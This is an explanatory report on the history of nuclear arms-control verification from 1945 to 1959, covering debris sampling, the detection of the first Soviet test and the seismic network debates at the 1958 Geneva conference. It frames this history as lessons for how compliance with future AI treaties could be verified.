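# The lag between new weapons and the means of verifying limits on them, and what it implies for AI

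## What it means to verify an arms agreement, and how a lag is measured

In arms control, states that might fight one another agree to limit the weapons they build, test or keep ready for use. Verification means judging whether a party is keeping such an agreement. Nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, and for years or decades afterwards no government could reliably check many of the limits that diplomats wanted to put on them. Treaties tended to cover what outsiders could check. For example, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, in part because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections an underground ban would need. Woolf (2011) observes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a survey for the US Congress, that agreements became more common once satellites and other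 remote sensors had matured.

The verification lag is the time between a weapon's first appearance and the point at which states can check a limit on it well enough to agree to one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) starts from the worry that states might settle on rules for AI but fail to reach a workable agreement because they would struggle to tell whether others were complying. The nuclear record is the obvious place to look for guidance because it includes, by Baker's count, more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements, against only two major ones in all other fields of arms control since the Second World War.

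The nuclear cases use some technical terms. The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres.

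### Why rivals want verification

Suppose two neighbours are on bad terms, and each would feel safer with a guard dog and less safe if the other had one. They agree that neither will keep a dog. Each would still most like to be the only owner and dreads being the only one without, so the promise is worth little to either unless he can find out whether the other has a dog.

Baker argues that when verification is weak, a party has less to fear from cheating and a motive to cheat pre-emptively, in case the other side already has. The others also have less chance of stopping it if it does. This assumes that the parties know verification is weak, and that each would rather cheat than be left exposed.

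Detecting a violation is useful only if it happens early, and American officials built their standard on this point in the 1970s. Woolf reports that they judged a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. Officials under President Reagan thought this too lax. Their standard of "effective" verification also covered violations with no military significance, because they believed that unanswered cheating does political harm. Woolf finds the two standards quite similar in practice, particularly once officials had a treaty to defend before the Senate. Some risk remains under either, since no treaty is "100% verifiable".

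Verification also discourages cheating, because a state that hides missiles must pay for the concealment and, Woolf notes, may have less confidence in their military value.

Governments sometimes only pretend that verification is their concern. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. According to one analysis, many of the officials who made the claim opposed any such pact. Negotiators on both sides also made proposals they knew the other would reject, which one historian called "onus-shifting". A stated worry about verification is therefore weak evidence that inadequate sensors were the real obstacle. Governments can also accept limits without detailed verification. When the United States and Russia signed a treaty on warhead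 numbers in 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that detailed verification measures were unnecessary because neither side had an interest in evading the terms.

### From data to a judgement

Suppose one of the neighbours listens at the fence every evening. This is monitoring, the collection of data on what the other party is doing. Hearing a bark one night is detection, or noticing that an event occurred. Identification is establishing what the event was, in this case whether the sound came from a resident dog, a visitor's dog or a television. Verification is judging from this evidence whether the promise is being kept, which includes deciding how much doubt to accept.

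Identifying an event is usually harder than detecting it. A seismograph, which records ground motion, may register a tremor too faint for anyone to classify as an earthquake or an explosion. A government can therefore have a sensor that detects nearly every event of interest and still lack the evidence to accuse anyone of a violation.

SIPRI's *Verification*, the book that contains the chapter on politics, describes further steps between the signal and the verdict. Someone must process the raw data and a specialist must analyse them, and the share of political judgement grows at each stage. Decision-makers most often receive a probability. SIPRI's example is a treaty that forbade either side to change a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 per cent, when the instruments of the day might establish such a change with only about 50 per cent confidence. Whether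 that is enough to accuse a rival is a political judgement.

Ifft explains in *Witness for the Prosecution* that inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because judging compliance may require information from sources other than what a team saw at one place on one day. Technical skill may not be enough to resolve the question afterwards either. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, success in resolving such questions often depends on politics, above all on how committed the parties are to arms control as a way of protecting themselves.

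### False alarms and missed violations

SIPRI defines a false alarm as an innocent event that sets off the process in the way a violation would. A neighbour listening for a forbidden dog will often mistake a television for one if he complains at every yelp, but he will miss a quiet dog if he waits for an hour of steady barking.

With the same equipment, fewer false alarms mean more missed violations. A hypothetical country might have 1,000 earthquakes a year that resemble small nuclear tests, and one secret test. Analysts who flag 1 per cent of the earthquakes might catch the test nine times out of ten, but they would also raise about ten false alarms, and a correct accusation would look much like the false ones. If they flagged only 0.1 per cent, they would raise about one false alarm a year but might catch the test only half the time. A better sensor, or a second kind of evidence, can reduce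 both false alarms and missed violations.

How strict verification should be depends on how much harm an undetected violation would do. SIPRI contrasts a government that insists on a 90 per cent chance of detection with the view that a 30 per cent chance would be enough to deter a cheat. The difference shrinks if the cheat needs several tests. If each test has an independent 30 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of five is 83 per cent.

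False alarms and missed violations both cause political problems. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites, and governments that felt forced to make pronouncements before analysts had finished with the data. Tolerating missed violations is no easier to defend in public. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, which counted as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That threshold of one per cent a year came to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or one tonne of plutonium annually, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, thought the main difficulty for any president would be the resulting headline.

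No amount of evidence can show that a party has never cheated, because inspectors may have visited the wrong site or gone on the wrong day. American sceptics of the 1970s and 1980s often said that "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which SIPRI rightly dismisses as a tautology. No sensor could have satisfied someone who treated this saying as a standard of proof.

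### Watching from outside and looking inside

National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, chiefly satellites, radars, listening posts and seismic stations, which it uses without the other side's cooperation. Intelligence services would run them with or without a treaty, but treaties have added protection. From the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. They left the term "national technical means" undefined. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the 1985 book, lists reasons that include avoiding endless haggling and leaving room for new techniques. It also notes that the lack of a definition leads to disputes whenever one side does not recognise a method as legitimate.

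Outside observation has limits that better cameras do not remove. *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (National Academies, 2021) notes that an observer cannot always tell from outside whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Past treaties mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, partly because of this limit and partly because there was little interest in stored weapons, which nobody could use in a surprise attack. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) explains that these treaties dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules.

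In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place on the monitored state's territory, which happens only where an agreement provides for it. The teaching text *Verification and implementation* distinguishes baseline inspections, which establish an opening inventory, from routine inspections, which follow a schedule, and challenge inspections, which respond to a suspicion. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile or look for the cause of a tremor, which a satellite may be unable to do.

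A state may refuse inspections because inspectors can learn more than they need to check compliance. SIPRI notes that one government office can treat a set of data as evidence of compliance while another uses the same data to aim missiles. Soviet negotiators held for decades that inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage, while their American counterparts held that disarmament promises without inspection were empty. SIPRI judges both positions sincere, though each side also exaggerated for effect. In one compilation, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive methods, as did six of nine Soviet ones. American support for inspection also had limits. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

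The line between the two families of tools rests as much on custom as on logic. SIPRI gives the example of a householder whose watchers photograph his property from the air, tap his telephone, open his post and question his guests. The usual terminology calls all of this "non-intrusive" because nobody has set foot on his land. Calogero, Goldberger and colleagues call the usefulness of inspection "vastly overrated" and complain about the time negotiators spent on how inspections should begin and proceed. Their view seems fair where sensors already provide the evidence, but it is a poor guide where the evidence is under a roof or inside a nose cone. Mayhew and colleagues think no single method is reliable without the others.

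### Four dates for every weapon

To speak of "the lag" is to compare two dates, and at least four are worth recording.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Existence | A state first tests or fields the weapon |
| Detectability | A sensor can detect the weapon, or the activity a treaty would limit |
| Confidence | The governments concerned believe that the sensor is good enough |
| Reliance | States sign a treaty whose limits depend on that sensor |

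Suppose a missile first flies in 1950. Satellites can photograph its launchers from 1958, officials come to trust the photographs in 1965, and in 1972 the rivals sign a treaty that depends on them. The lag is eight years to detectability, fifteen to confidence and twenty-two to reliance. Engineers might have shortened the first eight years. Between 1958 and 1965 the camera worked but officials doubted it, so open demonstrations or shared data might have helped. After 1965 the delay was political, and a sharper camera would not have shortened it. Citing the full twenty-two years as the time needed to invent the sensor would overstate that time by fourteen years. Unless qualified, "verification lag" in this report means the interval from existence to confidence.

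In practice, these dates are less exact. Detectability depends on the size of the event and on how hard the other side tries to hide it. A network that easily records a 100 kt explosion may miss one of 1 kt. Confidence is even harder to date, because experts disagree and governments keep secrets. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Sykes and Evernden, 1982) argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban on testing even against extreme efforts at evasion. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, by researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that even extensive networks inside a country could not ensure the identification of every underground explosion. The two claims are compatible, but they differ over how many missed explosions a treaty could survive, which the Livermore researchers left to political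 and military judgement. SIPRI observed in 1985 that in some states the perceived need for verification had stayed well ahead of progress in the methods, so a confidence date can move later even while the instruments improve.

Reliance can be hard to date. The 2002 treaty on warhead numbers contained no verification provisions, so it has no reliance date. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a worldwide sensor network that is largely operating. But the treaty has never entered into force, and the on-site inspections it provides for cannot begin until it does.

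## Atomic weapons, failed plans for inspection and the first test detection, 1945–1957

The United States exploded the first atomic device in July 1945 and dropped two bombs on Japan that August. In November the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there could be no adequate military defence against such weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. They proposed a United Nations commission to place atomic energy under international control. The General Assembly created it in January 1946 and asked it to propose measures including "effective safeguards by way of inspection".

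The United States then had no system for detecting atomic work from a distance. Lewis Strauss joined the new Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and soon asked whether the military could detect a Soviet test at long range. It could not, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford's account of the US Navy's part in the detection effort that followed. By then, American diplomats had spent a year promoting a worldwide control scheme that relied entirely on people on the ground.

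### Owning the plants instead of inspecting them

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson had asked five consultants to design that scheme. David Lilienthal, head of a federal electricity agency, chaired them, and one member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants began by looking for a workable inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard while nations ran their own atomic plants.

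The central difficulty with inspection was that a civil programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps. An atomic explosive is either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that a large plant has to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. A government could run such plants lawfully for peaceful purposes and then divert the product, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of scientists and probably students. They thought few capable people would want such work. They also pointed out that inspectors cannot look intelligently for a factory if they have never heard of its operating principle, so an agency that only policed would soon know less than the people it policed.

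They proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Nations could use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with the ore, so recognising a violation would be almost as easy as detecting the activity. The scheme relied on uranium being the only reasonably abundant natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits occur only in particular geological settings, which limited the area the Authority would have to survey.

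Barnard and colleagues conceded that a government might conceal even the vast effort that a bomb required. The Authority's geologists would have needed a standing right to enter any region. The plan also relied on "denaturing", mixing something into uranium-235 or plutonium that would spoil it for bombs but not for fuel. They estimated that a government that took the denatured fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. The plan therefore offered warning time but could not physically stop a determined state.

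### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' design and asked for "managerial control or ownership" of every dangerous activity. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he reasoned that this would make verification relatively simple, because a national enrichment plant would in itself be a clear violation.

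Baruch went further than the consultants on punishment. He proposed that no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator, because there would be no time for debate. He thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. The consultants' version had also left open when American production would end.

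Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons", as the American ambassador in Moscow put it in a cable home (Smith, 1946), and to destroy existing stocks. Controls could come afterwards. During the transition, each proposal would have favoured the country that made it. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still held bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making any.

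Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and Moscow would not give up its veto. When the UN commission voted on 31 December 1946, the Soviet Union abstained, objecting that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb, according to *International Control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Ten members voted in favour and only Poland joined the abstention. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and by early 1947 it had failed.

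By late 1946 the Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle. Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that a scientific adviser warned Molotov that October that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This was a small concession, because he had a veto in the Council. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either.

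Better sensors would therefore probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. But the lack of them may have made the plan harder to accept, because a control agency that could detect nothing from outside had to ask for ownership of mines and plants and access to any region. No government had ever granted a foreign body similar powers.

### How the United States learned to catch debris

While the diplomats argued, a few officials worked on the narrower problem of detecting a foreign atomic explosion without entering the country where it happened. When a bomb explodes in the air, its uranium or plutonium nuclei split into lighter nuclei called fission products, many of them radioactive. The fireball vaporises the bomb, and as the vapour cools, the fission products condense into fine particles that the wind can carry for thousands of kilometres. An aircraft can collect some of these particles by pushing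 air through filter paper, and a Geiger counter, which registers individual bursts of radiation, will show whether the paper is more radioactive than expected.

On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, made the Air Force responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The Air Force tried its methods on American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948. It then fitted filter scoops to B-29 weather aircraft that flew regular routes between Japan, Alaska and the North Pole, downwind of the Soviet Union. Northrup and Rock, two insiders who later wrote an account for the CIA's classified journal, describe repeated disputes over funding, with the programme's initial request of $30 million cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. An advisory committee under Oppenheimer was willing to fund debris sampling but thought that listening for distant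 sound waves showed little promise.

The Navy proposed a cheaper method, which was to test rainwater. Its researchers in Washington had noticed that their radiation detectors read higher when it rained, because rain washes particles out of a large volume of air. They collected rain on a clean aluminium roof of 1,000 square feet, ran it into a tank and added aluminium sulphate, which clumps together and drags suspended matter to the bottom. They asked for $80,000 to build a network of such stations, while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights. Water samples could also be used to check for past tests. In July 1948 a Navy chemist found no fission products in pond water on two Alaskan islands, and the team concluded that no Soviet air burst had occurred for several years. The rain stations in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, were ready by April 1949. Burr (2009), who edited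 a collection of the declassified documents, dates routine operation of the Air Force's interim network to the same spring.

### Dating an explosion from its fission products

Fission products also carry a clock. Each radioactive isotope (a variety of an element with a particular atomic weight) decays at its own fixed rate, and fission creates the various isotopes in known proportions. Two of them that Navy chemists separated from rainwater after the 1948 American tests were cerium-141, half of which decays in about 32 days, and cerium-144, half of which takes about 285 days. As a sample ages, the ratio of the first to the second falls. If $R_0$ is the ratio in fresh debris, $R$ the ratio in the sample, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ the two decay rates, the age is

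$$t = \frac{\ln(R_0/R)}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

With these two isotopes, if the ratio has dropped to 83 per cent of its initial value, the explosion happened about ten days earlier. A 5 per cent error in the measured ratio would shift that date by nearly three days, so analysts compared several isotopes and gave a range of dates. The comparison also helps to rule out a reactor leak, because a reactor produces fission products over weeks or months and their ratios would not all give the same date.

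### Alert 112

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, without announcing it. On 3 September a weather B-29 flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. The paper gave 85 counts per minute, enough for an alert only because the operators had halved the threshold from 100 at the start of August. A second paper from the same aircraft gave 153, which would have exceeded the old threshold too. It was the 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes.

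The Air Force sent out more aircraft to learn whether it had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. By 16 September, Northrup and Rock report, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. A contractor called Tracerlab analysed the debris, and the Los Alamos laboratory checked Tracerlab's results on separate material. American officials warned the British, who flew extra sorties and caught the cloud as it passed north of Scotland. Rainwater samples from Kodiak measured tens of thousands of counts per minute, far more than the aircraft filters. Navy analysts dated the explosion to no earlier than 24 August, and the Air Force placed it between 27 and 30 August. Meteorologists traced the winds back to a source in Asia. Chemists recovered plutonium from the rainwater, and its mix of isotopes indicated a bomb rather than a reactor accident.

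Analysts first searched the acoustic and seismic records and found no signal from the Soviet Union. They later re-examined the acoustic records, knowing roughly when to look, and found weak traces at two stations. They used these to determine the test's location, its hour and a yield of about 20 kt.

A panel that included Oppenheimer endorsed the findings, and on 23 September Truman announced that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." The United States had taken five days to find the first trace of the test and 25 days to announce the explosion publicly. Soviet leaders had not known that the United States could detect the test. Three days before Truman spoke, a CIA office repeated the estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

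In this case the sensor was ready about four months before the rival's weapon. That lead could easily have been lost. A review panel had recommended cutting the detection budget below what the Air Force had already committed, and by 16 September, while laboratories were still analyzing the debris, an order had gone out to stop further spending, which the Air Force had to get reversed. The official forecast put the first Soviet bomb in 1953, so anyone who had planned the network around it would have seen little reason to hurry.

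The success was also limited, because debris showed that a bomb had exploded and what kind it was, but not how many others existed or where the plants stood. Within weeks Air Force intelligence was projecting a Soviet ability to strike the north-western United States, though according to Burr the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. Verifying a ban on possessing bombs, which Baruch and Gromyko had both proposed in different ways, would have required evidence that debris could not provide. But by September 1949 the United States had good grounds to think it could monitor a ban on testing them in the air.

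### Why tests in the air and under water became hard to hide

An atmospheric explosion gives off other signals besides debris. The blast creates a pressure wave whose lowest frequencies, too deep for humans to hear, can travel thousands of kilometres and register on sensitive barometers. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules, and the moving electrons emit a sharp radio pulse. The fireball also produces an unusual double flash: it brightens, dims for an instant while the shock wave around it blocks the light, then brightens again as the shocked air cools and turns transparent. An underwater explosion is louder at a distance than an atmospheric one, because water carries sound well and some layers of the deep ocean trap it. Underwater microphones can detect it from across an ocean.

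These signals make up for one another's weaknesses. Lightning makes radio pulses and volcanoes make pressure waves, but neither produces fresh fission products. Debris takes days to arrive and gives only a rough location, while sound arrives within hours and can be used to locate the explosion. A government testing secretly in the air would have to suppress all these signals at once, or hope that wind and weather kept the debris away from every collector. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that by 1958 Western and Soviet experts agreed that monitors could readily detect tests in the atmosphere and in the ocean.

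### Fallout and the first talks on a test ban

Radioactive debris also gave the public a reason to want testing stopped. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, BRAVO, in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about 750 times that of the first Soviet bomb. Fallout, the debris that settles back to earth, covered a Japanese fishing boat, killed one man and made several others seriously ill. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan.

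Physicians and biologists who had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki warned of cumulative genetic harm, and the chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if testing continued. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. He and Ernest Lawrence also raised the prospect of a "95% clean" hydrogen bomb, though Richards and Zavales note that such a bomb would need a very high yield, and would have to explode at a very high altitude, to approach that figure. Many critics called the Atomic Energy Commission's 1955 report on fallout a biased defence of testing. The first argument for a test ban was thus about fallout rather than what monitors could detect, so an agreement that moved explosions out of the air would satisfy it even if testing continued elsewhere.

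By the mid-1950s both governments accepted that they had to discuss a test ban, but they repeated their 1946 dispute over sequence. The Soviet Union, which habitually objected that inspection was espionage, wanted testing to stop before a control system was set up. It had already rejected Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, under which each side would photograph the other from the air. The United States wanted controls in place before anyone signed, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret and gain a lead. The Soviet Union also proposed the ban as an end in itself, while the Western powers would accept it only as a step towards wider disarmament.

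At UN disarmament talks in London in 1957, Soviet delegates unexpectedly accepted control posts in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and the Pacific before a ban was signed, and offered to halt testing for two or three years. They also agreed to a British suggestion that technical working groups study how to monitor a ban. Those groups would have had little left to settle about explosions in the air. But on 19 September 1957 the United States set off a 1.7 kt device under the Nevada desert, and none of its radioactive products reached the surface, so aircraft had nothing to collect.

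## Underground tests and the Geneva Conference of Experts, 1957–1959

The Nevada test, code-named RAINIER, was a response to the fallout problem. In 1956 American test crews sometimes waited up to three weeks for a wind that would keep local fallout acceptable, and firing a device deep underground did not require waiting for the wind. The rock hid the flash and the debris, so foreign monitors could record only the shaking of the ground.

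An underground explosion compresses the surrounding rock, and the compression travels through the Earth as a P-wave, much as sound travels through air. P-waves are the fastest seismic waves, so they reach a distant station first, and analysts can locate their source by comparing arrival times at several stations. But earthquakes produce P-waves too, and about ten earthquakes a day worldwide make waves as large as RAINIER's.

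The US Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that instruments had detected RAINIER at distances of no more than 400 km. After seismologists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales found that this record contains many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. Data from a single station could not establish which of them came from Nevada, so the record was not good evidence of detection at 3,700 km.

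RAINIER was the only contained underground explosion on record when President Eisenhower's administration began to study whether it could police a test ban. Early in 1958 his science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel under Hans Bethe, a physicist who opposed unlimited testing. The Bethe Panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It also judged that a ban carried small risks and large political advantages. Opponents objected that the panel included no diplomats or political scientists, and Edward Teller added that it had ignored deliberate evasion. Both objections were fair, the first because deciding how much risk to accept is a political judgement.

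### The experts meet in Geneva

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick and proposed a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first replied that a test ban was a political matter, then agreed in May. The Soviet government considered a treaty certain and expected the experts to work out its details, while the Americans wanted them to find out whether a treaty was possible.

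The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk led the American scientists, who were accompanied by three fairly junior State Department observers. Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Washington wanted its scientists to work out the number and location of control posts but never told them how much risk the United States would accept.

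Underground tests were the hardest problem. The Soviet scientists were more optimistic about them than the Western ones, and argued that theory and records of TNT explosions could fill the gaps in the evidence. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a contemporary account for the CIA, Scoville recalls a Soviet Nobel laureate saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But Scoville also reports that the RAINIER data gradually persuaded the Soviet side that identifying underground tests was difficult.

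Western scientists had their own reason to stress the difficulties, since the West, as Jacobson and Stein point out, insisted on international control and had to prove it was necessary. Neither side would reveal how well its own secret detection system worked. Fedorov once tried to show what Soviet monitors could do by listing the times of 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer. The Americans had attempted 32, but only 30 had gone off, so they concluded that his list came from a source other than monitoring, possibly intercepted radio messages.

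### First motion

The experts accepted only one way to tell an earthquake from an explosion, which was the direction the ground first moved at each station. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the surrounding rock in some directions and pulling it in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first motion at any one station would show that the event was an earthquake.

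The first-motion test can identify an earthquake, but it cannot prove that an event was an explosion. If every station records an upward movement, the event may still be an earthquake whose downward movements reached places without instruments. More stations make this less likely. If an earthquake's first movement is upward in half of all directions and downward in the other half, the chance that five randomly placed stations all record an upward movement is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. The Western scientists required a clear first motion at five stations.

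In practice the signal is often hard to read. The ground is never quite still, and many P-waves emerge gradually from this background noise with no obvious first movement up or down. Weaker events require closer stations, so the size of the network depended heavily on the smallest explosion it had to identify. A seismograph record could also be faked by swapping a few wires, which would make a downward movement appear as an upward one, or the reverse. The Western delegates therefore refused to rely on stations staffed entirely by the country under suspicion.

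### Three designs for a network

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The Soviet scientists apparently chose the spacing for detecting sound waves from explosions in the air, and expected existing earthquake stations to help detect underground tests. Western scientists estimated that the Soviet design would detect and identify 5 per cent of underground explosions of 1 kt, 50 per cent of those of 5 kt and 90 per cent of those of 20 kt.

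Fisk's delegation asked two physicists to design an alternative: Harold Brown, the future defense secretary, and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. They calculated that a network able to identify 90 per cent of 1 kt underground explosions, using first motion at five stations, would need about 650 stations worldwide. The Americans called the result a presentation, not a proposal, and Fedorov made clear that Moscow would not accept it.

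William Penney, who led the British delegation, then offered a compromise. He used the same method as Brown and Latter but aimed for reliable identification at 5 kt instead of 1 kt. This cut the network to 160–170 land posts and about ten ships. Each land post would have about ten seismometers, so that analysts could combine their records to reduce noise. The posts would stand about 1,000 km apart in earthquake zones. The Soviet Union would have 15 to 20 posts, each with 30 or more staff. Scoville reports that a Soviet design for 5 kt would have used 130 posts, but the Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure near the end of the conference.

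Penney's network would identify about 90 per cent of earthquakes whose signals matched explosions of 5 kt or more. Soviet experts estimated that the rest would number 20 a year, and American experts estimated 100. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these unidentified events. Seismic records might place an event within about five miles, and the team would then search for recent tunnels, instruments or signs of heavy transport. To prove a violation, it might have to drill hundreds of feet down for a radioactive sample. The network would leave many more events unidentified at lower yields, so Scoville suggested inspecting a random selection as a deterrent.

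The experts agreed that an inspection group could be sent to a suspicious site but left open who would decide to send one. Western governments wanted any unidentified event to qualify automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto in each case. This disagreement later became a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year.

Scoville came away believing the Soviet Union had no plan to cheat. Its delegates had pressed for a network sensitive to 1 kt, which a government planning secret tests would be unlikely to want, and had accepted inspection in principle. This is reasonable evidence of Soviet intentions, though a sensitive network would have been less of a threat to a cheating government that could veto the inspections that followed a detection.

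In their final communiqué, quoted in the United Nations' *Disarmament* (1989), the experts called a "workable and effective control system" technically feasible "with certain capabilities and limitations". Jacobson and Stein suspect that most readers took this to mean simply that a ban could be policed. Fisk had tried hard to learn from Washington whether Penney's network was an acceptable risk, but had received no assurance. For underground tests, the agreed technical document relied on extrapolation from a single nuclear explosion. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year once they began.

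### HARDTACK II and the revised estimates

All three nuclear powers hurried to test before the talks opened. The American series in Nevada that October, HARDTACK II, included eight underground explosions, but only two, LOGAN (5 kt) and BLANCA (19 kt), gave seismic data good enough to assess a monitoring system.

The new records made American seismologists doubt their reading of RAINIER. They had estimated its seismic magnitude at 4.25, on a logarithmic scale where each extra unit means ground motion ten times as large. They now decided that seven stations had recorded unusually strong waves, and reduced the estimate to 4.06, a change smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 either way. The lower estimate meant that more earthquakes could be confused with the same explosion, because smaller earthquakes are more common. By the usual rule of thumb that earthquakes become about ten times rarer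 with each unit of magnitude, the number of similar earthquakes would have risen by only about half.

The announced revision was far larger. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the number of earthquakes equivalent to a given yield might be ten to fifteen times the earlier estimate. First motion also looked less reliable, because the signal had to be at least three times as strong as the noise, rather than twice as seismologists had assumed. Wadsworth concluded that Penney's network would reach 90 per cent identification at about 20 kt instead of 5 kt. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes a smaller revision, in which the threshold roughly doubled.

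The Soviet delegation at first refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified. This objection was weak, since the Americans had compared the two models on small chemical explosions and found that their own performed better. Soviet scientists raised stronger objections late in 1959, when a technical working group examined the records. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded BLANCA and LOGAN had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also averaged in stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from the explosions. Stations in this "shadow zone" receive weak signals because a layer deep in the upper mantle slows seismic waves and spreads them out. Including them lowered the magnitudes assigned to the explosions, which made monitoring look harder. The Americans replied that an average should use all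 the points. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, notes that the scientists disagreed along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data.

### Romney's estimate and what became of it

Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, gave the most influential estimate when he told Congress in 1959 that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. No government could have inspected hundreds of sites a year on a rival's territory. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

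Romney had combined several estimates, and later work indicated that each had made a test ban look harder to verify than it was. He estimated that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred each year, but the later figure is about 7,500. He expected a network like Penney's to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but the later estimate is 3 to 3.5. The formula he apparently used to convert magnitude into yield also made Soviet explosions look harder to detect than they were.

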